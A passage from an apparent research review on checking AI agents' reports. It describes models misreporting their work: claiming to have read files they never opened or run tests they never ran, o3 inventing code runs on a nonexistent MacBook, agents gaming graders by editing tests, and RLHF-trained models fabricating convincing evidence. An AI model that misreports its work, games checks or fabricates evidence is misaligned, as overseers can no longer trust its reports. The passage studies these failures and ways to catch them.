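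Twelve models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The model explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, so about 80.4% misled the reader. The share that misled the reader ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Models reported the gap honestly in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 once wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and described a group of 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

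Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews that covered at least part of every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but the admission warned readers that the review was incomplete.

Every prompt included the question about scope, so the study cannot show whether asking it makes agents more honest. It does show that specific answers can be checked automatically. For example, a program can refute "I read all 221 modules" by comparing it with the list of files the agent opened. Vaguer wording is harder to refute. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" after opening 21 of them, but the researchers classified this as an omission rather than a false claim because "cross-checked" need not mean "read". An overseer would do better to ask the agent for a list of the files it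 opened, or take that list from the record, than to ask for a description of the review.

In a second experiment, six models did the same jobs, either alone or with an instruction to delegate substantial parts to other agents. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but it did not fix the reporting, because the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete.

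A model can also read a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In its reports on those runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The record can show that the model read the file, but not that it checked each line.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers made the collections of files large and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour.

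### What reports leave out

Checking every claim in a report still misses whatever the report leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much reports leave out in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions that had both a log and a final report. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. They also asked a model to reconstruct the kinds of action in each log from the report alone, and its reconstructions scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

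Most of this omission is unavoidable, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But the amount left out barely helps predict whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where that happened.

About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass." A log can confirm such a claim only if it contains the action that checked the outcome. The agent that made this claim had searched the test files several times but never run them. For each claimed outcome, an overseer can look for the command that would have established it, and treat the claim as unsupported if there isn't one.

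When an agent did what it had originally planned, its report followed the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (the correlation was 0.55). This measure is coarse because it compares only the types of action and their order. If diagnoses follow the same pattern, an agent that sets out to fix a race condition but changes something else may still report a race condition.

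Even a claim that matches the record may be too strong if the record contains only easy tests. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and gave them two example cases to practise on. Among the agents built from scratch, those that scored 90 or more out of 100 in development averaged 9.9 on hidden cases.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Storing each claim with its evidence makes it easier to check. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for a finished or running session. It keeps the original record, groups related entries into steps, and adds links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim back to the command or file behind it.

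In one example, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the links showed that the agent had passed its first tests, looked at how similar functions treat missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a test for it, and then run the tests again. A reviewer could see which run covered which behaviour. However, a model infers the groupings and links, and it can get them wrong. Kim and colleagues presented two worked examples but did not measure how accurate the links are or whether they help people find mistakes.

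Other designs differ in what they store. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) gives each claim one label for how it relates to the evidence and recommends what the author should do about the claim. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) stores the claim, the evidence and the result of the check separately, so a later finding can overturn the claim without erasing its history. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds a field for what the evidence does not establish. In the case of the silent audio, that field in the entry for the successful build would have had to list the cause of the silence.

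Who keeps the record also matters. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a checkable claim must first name the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the claim is undecidable if required evidence is missing. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws on that paper's result that a record written only by the party under examination cannot show that nothing was left out, even if nobody has tampered with it. For example, an agent could run an unreliable test five times and file only the pass. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore requires a commitment to the full set of records, so that a missing one can be detected. This is a reason for an overseer to have the software that runs the agent write the log.

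There is some evidence that organizing the material helps models acting as checkers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, altered programs so that some behaviour departed from the documentation while all existing tests still passed. For example, one altered program graded answers by similarity of meaning when the documentation called for an exact match. Eight models looked for such changes and for other decisions a user would want to know about. In most settings, they did better when software had first grouped the evidence and linked it to its sources than when they worked from the original files or conversation. Unlike LEDGER, this software builds its links with fixed rules rather than a model.

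### Giving reviewers the whole record

Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer finds more bugs when it can see how the code was written. They collected 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks, along with the full record of the agent's work on each. A model compared each solution with a reference solution and listed the problems, 882 in all. On code that people had already reviewed, the same procedure recovered about 81% of the human reviewers' comments. The researchers then measured how many of the problems reviewing agents found when given different material. They looked separately at 51 problems that explained why a solution had failed its task.

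| What the reviewer received besides the code | All problems found | Problems behind task failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full record | 25.9% | not reported |
| Only the messages to and from the agent | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| The full record, with an instruction to select useful evidence first | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| The full record, to consult after reading the code | 27.1% | 32.5% |
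| The full record, turned into a list of questions first | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The full record alone helped little. For code by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three coding models in these tests, it slightly reduced the number of problems reviewers found. They opened only about a tenth of the record's text.

In the best method, the reviewer wrote a list of questions before looking at the code. For each priority question, it had to cite an event in the record and name a place in the code, a case that might break it, and a check to run. This amounts to demanding specific, falsifiable claims. In one record, from work on FastAPI, a framework for building web services, a test had failed because the wrong one of two settings took precedence. After a repair, all 11 tests passed. On its list, the reviewer asked whether the repair also worked when one group of settings sat inside another. It ran a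 simple version of that case and got an error.

The agent's messages alone worked nearly as well, even without the commands and their results. They contain the agent's plans and assumptions, like the promise in the cattrs case that hooks would still work. A reviewer can use such a statement as a lead even if it is false, as long as it is specific enough to suggest a test.

Some of the improvement may have come from knowing the task description, which reviewers given only the code did not get and all the others could find in the record or the messages. Some may also have come from the much greater amount of work that the list of questions required. A typical review cost $1.13 to $2.06 with the list, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the code alone, and adding the messages to the code raised the cost by only a few cents. Reviewers with the list wrote about as many comments as those without it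 (1,994 and 1,945), so they did not find more problems simply by commenting more. But Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, and even the best method missed about seven problems in ten.

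## Training models on checked steps

Checking a report catches false claims only after the model has made them. A developer can also use the check as a reward during training, so that the model learns to make claims that pass. Whether its diagnoses become more truthful depends on what the check can detect. If the checker cannot tell them apart, a model that has learned to open the right files or write steps that look sound gets the same reward as one that understands the bug.

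### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Outcome supervision trains or grades a model only on its final result, while process supervision does so on its intermediate steps. In the nightly billing job, an outcome reward would depend on whether the duplicates stop after the patch. A process reward would also depend on whether a worker adds the order number only at line 219, and whether two workers collided before the number was added.

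Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision in 2022, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On grade-school problems, both led to about the same share of right answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer human labels. But to get reliable reasoning steps, they needed either step labels or a learned scorer that imitated those labels. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.4% of those from their best system contained reasoning errors, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

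In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and many more labels. People read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, to estimate each step's probability of being correct. Its score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so one step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score.

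GPT-4 wrote many answers to each of 500 test problems, and the answer with the highest score from the scorer was right 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the highest-scoring of 100 answers was right 72.9% of the time. Using a scorer trained only on final results gave 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

A smaller experiment by Lightman and colleagues suggests why. They trained scorers on identical solutions with different labels, and labels for each step worked best. Among whole-solution labels, a strong model's judgement of the reasoning worked better than a check of the final answer. A final-answer check approves solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the scorer learns to approve them too.

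This is good evidence that step labels help a model recognise sound reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately left GPT-4's own problem-solving untrained, so their results don't show what happens when a model is trained to earn high scores. The scorer has flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised directly on step scores can exploit them without reasoning any better. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the scorer rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

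Multiplying the probabilities also favors explanations with fewer steps. If the scorer gives every step a probability of 0.99, a ten-step explanation scores 0.90 and a forty-step one scores 0.67. A model trained on that product could raise its score by leaving out true details, much as it could if it were scored on the share of its claims that are supported.

### Step rewards for coding agents

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone runs the final tests. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a pass or fail at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Paying people to label every step would be expensive, so recent methods take their labels from existing material.

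*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards an agent for seeing the files that a correct change requires and for making the failing tests pass. The reward for a step is the progress it adds towards these milestones, so reopening a file adds no reward. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) starts from the developers' patch. Each line implies something that an engineer had to find out first, such as a file path or the program's behaviour at runtime, and the method scores an agent's steps by their progress towards those discoveries. *SWE-TRACE* trains a scorer to apply a written rubric to each step.

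These rewards are easier to verify than a person's opinion of an explanation, but they mostly measure actions. An agent that opens the file containing line 212 gets the reward whether or not it understands the line. A learned scorer could judge the reasoning itself, but it would make more mistakes. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained one to score the steps a model takes when it writes a test to expose a bug. The scorer agreed with human-verified labels on 77.1% of steps. If its errors were independent, it would judge all ten steps of a ten-step run correctly only about 7% of the time.

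Leaving the steps unrewarded also has a drawback. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which agents had fixed a real bug well enough to pass the tests. They scored each run on whether the agent had taken similar steps to other successful runs at the same task and moved sensibly from exploring to editing to testing. They classed 10.7% of the runs as Lucky Passes, in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress or skipped verification. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Public collections of training runs commonly keep every run that passes, so a model trained on them also learns from the lucky ones.

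A Lucky Pass doesn't necessarily involve a false diagnosis, since an agent can work haphazardly and still end up understanding the bug. The label depends on a cutoff on a tidiness score. To measure how often the diagnosis is based on a wrong account of events, researchers need to know what happened between the defect and the failure.

### The right cause by the wrong path

Large online services often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that call one another. When one fails, the failure spreads, and the service that raises the alarm may be several calls away from the one at fault. Benchmarks for diagnosing these failures used to record only the faulty service, but several now also record the route the failure took. For example, *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) includes 400 cases that score an agent on the evidence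 it considered, because a label for the faulty service alone can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck".

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 cases built by injecting known faults and following their effects forwards. Eleven models named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases on average, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So in roughly a fifth of the cases where a model named a right service, it had no correct account of how the fault had spread. The models named the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

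Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, measured how much of the route agents get right. They worked out the true route for 500 incidents and compared it with the one each agent reported, over 5,000 runs. Their measure for links is

2 × (links in both routes) / (links reported + links in the true route).

If the true route has three links and an agent reports three, two of them correct, it scores 0.67. No configuration averaged more than that, even on incidents where it named the right culprit. Switching one system from a Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of incidents where it named the right culprit from 79.2% to 90.0%. On those incidents, though, its average score for links rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so its account of what the culprit had done was hardly better.

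Each link is a causal claim that someone could test, and agents often didn't. Lu and colleagues read 154 runs that had blamed the wrong service. In 54.0% of Sonnet's and 68.3% of Qwen's, the agent had asserted that trouble passed between two services without looking at the records of calls between them. Sonnet also misread the direction of a fault, or made a similar error about what the data meant, in 86.0% of its failures. (The agents reported their routes in answer to a final prompt, which did not require them to have checked each link. A prompt that did might have produced shorter and more accurate routes.)

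A model can also do the opposite and ignore a route it has worked out. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) studied a small model that examined several suspects and the connections between them in every run. In 68% of runs, its final answer departed from its own analysis. It followed the example in its prompt instead. When the example had the same root cause as the new incident, the model was right 56% of the time, compared with 16% without such an example. When the example had a different cause, 44% of the model's answers copied the name of that cause.

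That result weakens the case for process supervision, which assumes that better steps lead to better answers. If the model's answer doesn't depend on its written steps, rewarding those steps can improve the written analysis without changing the diagnosis.

### Rewarding evidence the agent has inspected

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tests such a reward. Its benchmark plants faults in databases and records which objects lie on the path from the fault to the symptom. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and nothing raises an error. The cause is a table of exchange rates that supplies the previous day's rates. Payments use the rates, revenue uses the payments, and the dashboard shows the revenue. Suppose two agents both blame the exchange-rate table, but one inspected the rates and payments and traced the connections, while the other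 read only the dashboard figure and a log, and guessed. *DataTrace* counts a correct answer as grounded if the agent inspected at least half of the path, so only the first agent's answer qualifies.

Seven leading models named the right cause 48% of the time, and on average 18% of a model's right answers were ungrounded. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 68.8% of the time, with 14.8% of those answers ungrounded. All 75 ungrounded answers came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message, while all 105 right answers about silently wrong data were grounded. Error messages can reveal the cause. In a pilot with renamed columns, the message showed which column was at fault, and GPT-5 named the right cause every time while inspecting on average about a third of the path. However, an agent that reads the cause in a message does have some evidence, which counts for little under this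 measure.

The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in three ways and tested each version on about 500 attempts.

| Training | Named the right cause | Right answers that were ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| Imitating reference paths | 17.1% | 52.1% |
| Tuning on a fixed set of correct answers | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for inspected evidence | 36.7% | 5.4% |

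In the last method, the model attempts each task several times, and training strengthens whatever the better-scoring attempts did. Both accuracy and grounding improved. Imitation made both worse. After studying reference paths, the model inspected an average of only 7% of the path, so it had learned to give answers almost without looking. Models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on written explanations failed in a similar way, stating results for experiments they had not run. (One of the published figures for imitation must be wrong, because they imply more ungrounded right answers than right answers.)

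The gain from reinforcement learning is the best evidence here that rewarding checkable steps can make diagnoses more accurate, but it has weaknesses. The table includes no version given the same training with a reward for the answer alone, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself. The measure records which objects an agent opened, not whether it used them, as Kwok and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could therefore raise its score by opening more objects. The gain also did not always last. In a longer experiment, the ungrounded share fell from 50.7% to 18.5% after one round of training, rose to 48.2% after the next, and ended at 32.8%. Even the best version in the table blamed the wrong object 63% of the time.

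### A grader that requires a working repair

A stricter reward would credit an explanation only after the model had acted on it successfully. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, which grades this way. Its tasks involve code that trains AI models, where a bug can make the result worse without causing an error. In one task, a pass through the training data finishes without processing any of it. In another, the program leaves part of the model's error out of the total it reports.

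The agent receives the complete code with one such bug. It has to reproduce the fault, repair it, and run a command that exercises the affected behaviour. A hidden test then runs on the repaired code. A judging model also reads the patch, the log and the written answer, and scores three things:

- whether the patch is a credible repair, even if it differs from the reference
- whether the log shows a relevant test that really ran, and the answer reports its result without inventing evidence
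- whether the patch leaves unrelated behaviour and the tests alone

Listing the source code or checking that it compiles doesn't count as a test. An explanation without a working repair fails.

An AI agent wrote the benchmark. Its first versions were too easy. The agent's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored above 92 out of 100 on them. A human then told the agent to use jobs lasting several hours, supply complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. On the resulting version, Muse Spark scored 64.2 and an outside model, Nemotron, scored 48.8. On the best version the agent made without the human's advice, they scored 88.1 and 83.8. Because the three changes were made together and there are only ten tasks, nobody can say how much testing the code's behaviour contributed.

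The grader has no criterion for whether the stated cause is true, so an agent that fixed the bug but gave the wrong cause could get full marks if it reported its test honestly. The grader would catch an invented test run, a common kind of false claim, but using its score as a training reward would still reward the repair far more than the diagnosis.

Any such reward also gives the agent a reason to cheat, for instance by editing the test. Li and colleagues checked whether models can catch this in HackBench, a set of 169 long research runs in which an agent had gamed its grader. The researchers had inserted the cheating in 128 of these runs. A typical run had 264 commands, only one of which was the cheat. The monitoring model had to identify the exact commands used to cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.65, where 1 means finding all of those commands and flagging no others.

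### Critics that invent faults

Developers also ask critics, models trained to find mistakes in another model's work, to point to the exact fault. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI described a critic called CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers therefore knew of at least one real bug in each program and could train the critic on people's ratings of its critiques.

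CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When the researchers made it write longer critiques, by forcing it to quote more passages of the code and favouring critiques with more quotations, it reported more real bugs and more false ones. A complaint that quoted a specific line could still be wrong. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, presumably because the person could discard some of them.

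A critic rewarded only for the right verdict can still give wrong reasons for it, just as a debugging model can name the right cause after faulty reasoning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs by listing the faults in each proof and then giving a score. If the reward depends only on the score, the grader can correctly give a bad proof a low score but make up the fault.

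To fix this, DeepSeek had another model check whether the faults named in the grader's critique existed and whether they justified the score. The grader's reward then depended on both its score and this judgement. The average rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while its scores for the proofs remained about as accurate.

The extra reward improved the reasons but not the verdicts. Even the improvement in the reasons is uncertain, because the 0.96 rating came from the same kind of model that supplied the reward. Some of the gain could come from the grader learning to give reasons that this kind of model rates highly. Software allows a better second check than mathematics written in prose, because a computer can run the program on the input that a critic says makes it fail.

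### What a guess is worth

Ideally, a critic or debugging model that finds nothing would report that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common grading methods discourage such reports. If a right answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes or fails.

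They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9.

The penalty also gives the model a reason to test a report before submitting it. Suppose the model has no suspect other than the one in the line-212 report, which has a 0.4 probability of being right. A passed log test would raise that probability to 0.76, a failed one would lower it to 0.04, and each result is equally likely. With no penalty, the model should submit the report whatever the log shows, so its expected score is 0.4 with or without the test. With a threshold of 0.5, submitting the untested report has an expected score of −0.2. If the model runs the test, submits after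 a pass and abstains after a failure, its expected score is 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.24), or 0.26.

Demanding specific claims without such a penalty makes matters worse. A grader that accepts only an exact line number gives no credit for "a race condition in the cache" or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure of the line does best by guessing.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that o4-mini got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by right answers puts the older model first, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. It may be harder for a model to judge its confidence in a diagnosis that depends on a long chain of steps than in a short factual answer.

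### Rewarding an admission of failure

While training GPT-5, OpenAI included tasks that the model could not complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, its earlier model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Deception fell proportionally less in a sample resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where the share of reasoning responses that OpenAI judged deceptive went from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

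This kind of reward works only if the trainer knows the task is impossible. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by giving up on a bug it might have solved. A trainer can easily make a task impossible by removing an image or breaking a tool, but when the evidence is an old log, nobody may know whether it is enough to identify a root cause.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to follow its answer with a second message, a confession, that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. A model that has faked a test result can therefore keep any reward it got for the fake and get more for admitting it.

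The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way. When it had broken its instructions or hidden a shortcoming, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI's summary gives an average of 4.4% for cases in which the model broke its instructions and failed to confess. If that is a share of all cases, it also depends on how often the model broke its instructions. The judge is again a model, so it might accept a confession that only sounds candid.

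Smyth and colleagues found that later models still misreport their work when the admission is part of the ordinary report, even when prompts asked agents how they had scoped their reviews. The experiment did not test separate confessions, which may work better.

A confession is most useful to an overseer when the model knows something that its report leaves out, such as that it never ran the tests. It is less useful when the model believes a wrong diagnosis, such as that line 212 produced duplicates that a restart actually caused. Joglekar and colleagues found that missed confessions mostly came from a model that did not realise it had done anything wrong.

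## Invented detail and its effect on human reviewers

Most overseers can only question a model, not retrain it. The main objection to demanding specific claims is that the model may invent details, and people may believe the invented claims because they are detailed.

### A laptop that did not exist

In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of OpenAI's o3 they tested had no tool for running code, but it often told users that it had run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and said it had used a program to generate and test it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model said it had miscopied it into the chat. When the user asked for the original, the model said the number was lost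 because it had closed the program. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer.

The user's questions produced more details, but these made the story harder to test. For example, the closed program was the reason given for why the user could never see the real prime.

The researchers then had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hold many such conversations automatically. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. The researchers suggested two explanations but tested neither. Training may have rewarded right answers without regard to how the model described its work. The model's private reasoning was also missing from the conversation by the next turn, so when a user asked how it had found the number, it no longer had access to that reasoning,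 and a plausible story may have been the easiest thing to write. Because the conversations were meant to bring out false claims, they don't show how common such claims are in ordinary use.

Newer models still invent actions, even when they have real tools. In a 2026 example, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one. Developers can train models to give better answers under questioning. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the confession experiment with GPT-5, gives figures from five tests for hallucination, here meaning false or unfounded statements.

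| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the rest. About 78% of the answers with a confession contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of those without one. Confessions are therefore a useful signal, but the model was trained to give them, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept. An overseer who puts the same question to an ordinary model may get results closer to those of the closed program.

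### Details that nobody can check

Some claims in the prime-number conversation are easier for an overseer to check than others. Anyone with the right software can test whether a number is prime, and the software that runs the model can show whether the model started a program. But a slip in copying would leave no record, so nothing could confirm or refute it. The overseer can dismiss that detail only by knowing that the model had nothing to copy from, and many users don't know which tools a model has.

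Suppose the overseer of the nightly billing job asks how the model knows that the collision happens at line 212. The model might answer that it ran two workers on a test server and saw duplicates in 3 of 200 runs, which the overseer could check against the trajectory. It might instead answer that it considered the scheduler carefully and ruled it out, or that it has seen the same pattern in many similar systems. These statements make the report sound more thorough, but the overseer cannot check them and should give them no weight.

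The wording of the overseer's question probably matters too. "How did you find this?" and "Are you sure?" invite a story about the model's past work. A model can also invent answers to "Which command showed this, and what did it print?" and "What will the log show for the next duplicated order?", but the overseer can catch it by checking the first answer against the record of the model's work and the second against the log.

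### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but more than half still made the mistake when the researchers reworded the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement.

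Another of their examples is closer to debugging. One group of people rated a deadly flood caused by a California earthquake as more likely than another group rated a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine by giving it a cause. In the same way, a collision between lines 212 and 219 makes the duplicated orders easier to imagine than "something in the cache" does.

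People make this mistake less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the narrower group the higher figure. The share fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. An overseer might get a similar benefit by asking, "Out of 100 reports like this one, how many would have the right line?"

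### More facts, and more wrong ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of how detail persuades. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

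The extra claims were less accurate. Under the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A typical conversation therefore went from about two inaccurate claims to more than nine. (Another model rated most of the claims, but its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.)

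People seem to have given false claims about as much credit as true ones, as one would expect if they couldn't tell them apart. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

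A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. The number of checkable claims also predicted which human persuaders did better.

Political opinions are a poor stand-in for bug diagnoses, because many have no right answer and the participants had little reason to check anything. Still, checkable claims can evidently persuade people who don't check them, and demanding specific claims produces more checkable claims.

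### Training a model on what people approve

The models in that experiment had instructions to persuade, but a model can also become more convincing when its developers only want it to be right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. This method rewards a model for answers that get high ratings from people or, more often, from a scorer built to imitate people.

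In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. After training, the model was hardly more accurate, but reviewers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. After training with a different scorer, based on chatbot users' general preferences, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

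The model had also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it was more convincing. For one question about open-access journals, the untrained model argued in general terms that publishers would have more money to invest. The trained model presented fabricated quotations with named researchers, dates and sums in the billions. A reviewer agreed with the wrong answer, noting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The reviewer could have checked these details by searching the passage for the quotations, but three minutes left little time to do so.

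In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one by running it and writing their own tests. After training, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which left reviewers more dependent on their tests.

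The programs in the programming experiment came without explanations, so the result is not evidence about persuasive explanations. The model misled people far more often when its reward copied the reviewer's weak checks than when it was rewarded for real correctness. Both models had only about seven billion parameters and are now old, and ten programmers are a small sample. But developers still have to choose what to reward, and rewarding a model for explanations that reviewers like would similarly encourage it to supply impressive figures.

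### Quotations that readers know are real

Detail can also help people find the truth. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges answered a question about a short story they were not allowed to read. Two people who had read it argued for different answers and could quote short passages. The software highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow so judges could tell they were real. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story.

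For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. These judges were right 74% of the time, and advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. The adviser also had highlighted quotations, all of them real, and revealed slightly more new text per round than the two debaters together, so a lack of verified detail doesn't explain the mistakes. In about half of these judges' mistakes, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and there was no opposing debater to point to the passage the adviser had left out.

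In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters that quoted from a story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly and as unverified if it did not, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Human judges were right 88% of the time with two debaters and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time.

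The same study also varied the evidence, though only with a language model as the judge. The judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, which means the debaters' arguments helped the wrong answers more than the right ones.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Optimizing for persuasion therefore helped the judge when an opponent with access to the same story could answer, whereas it misled the reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence, since otherwise a debater could make up a different story.

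### Asking people for details that can be checked

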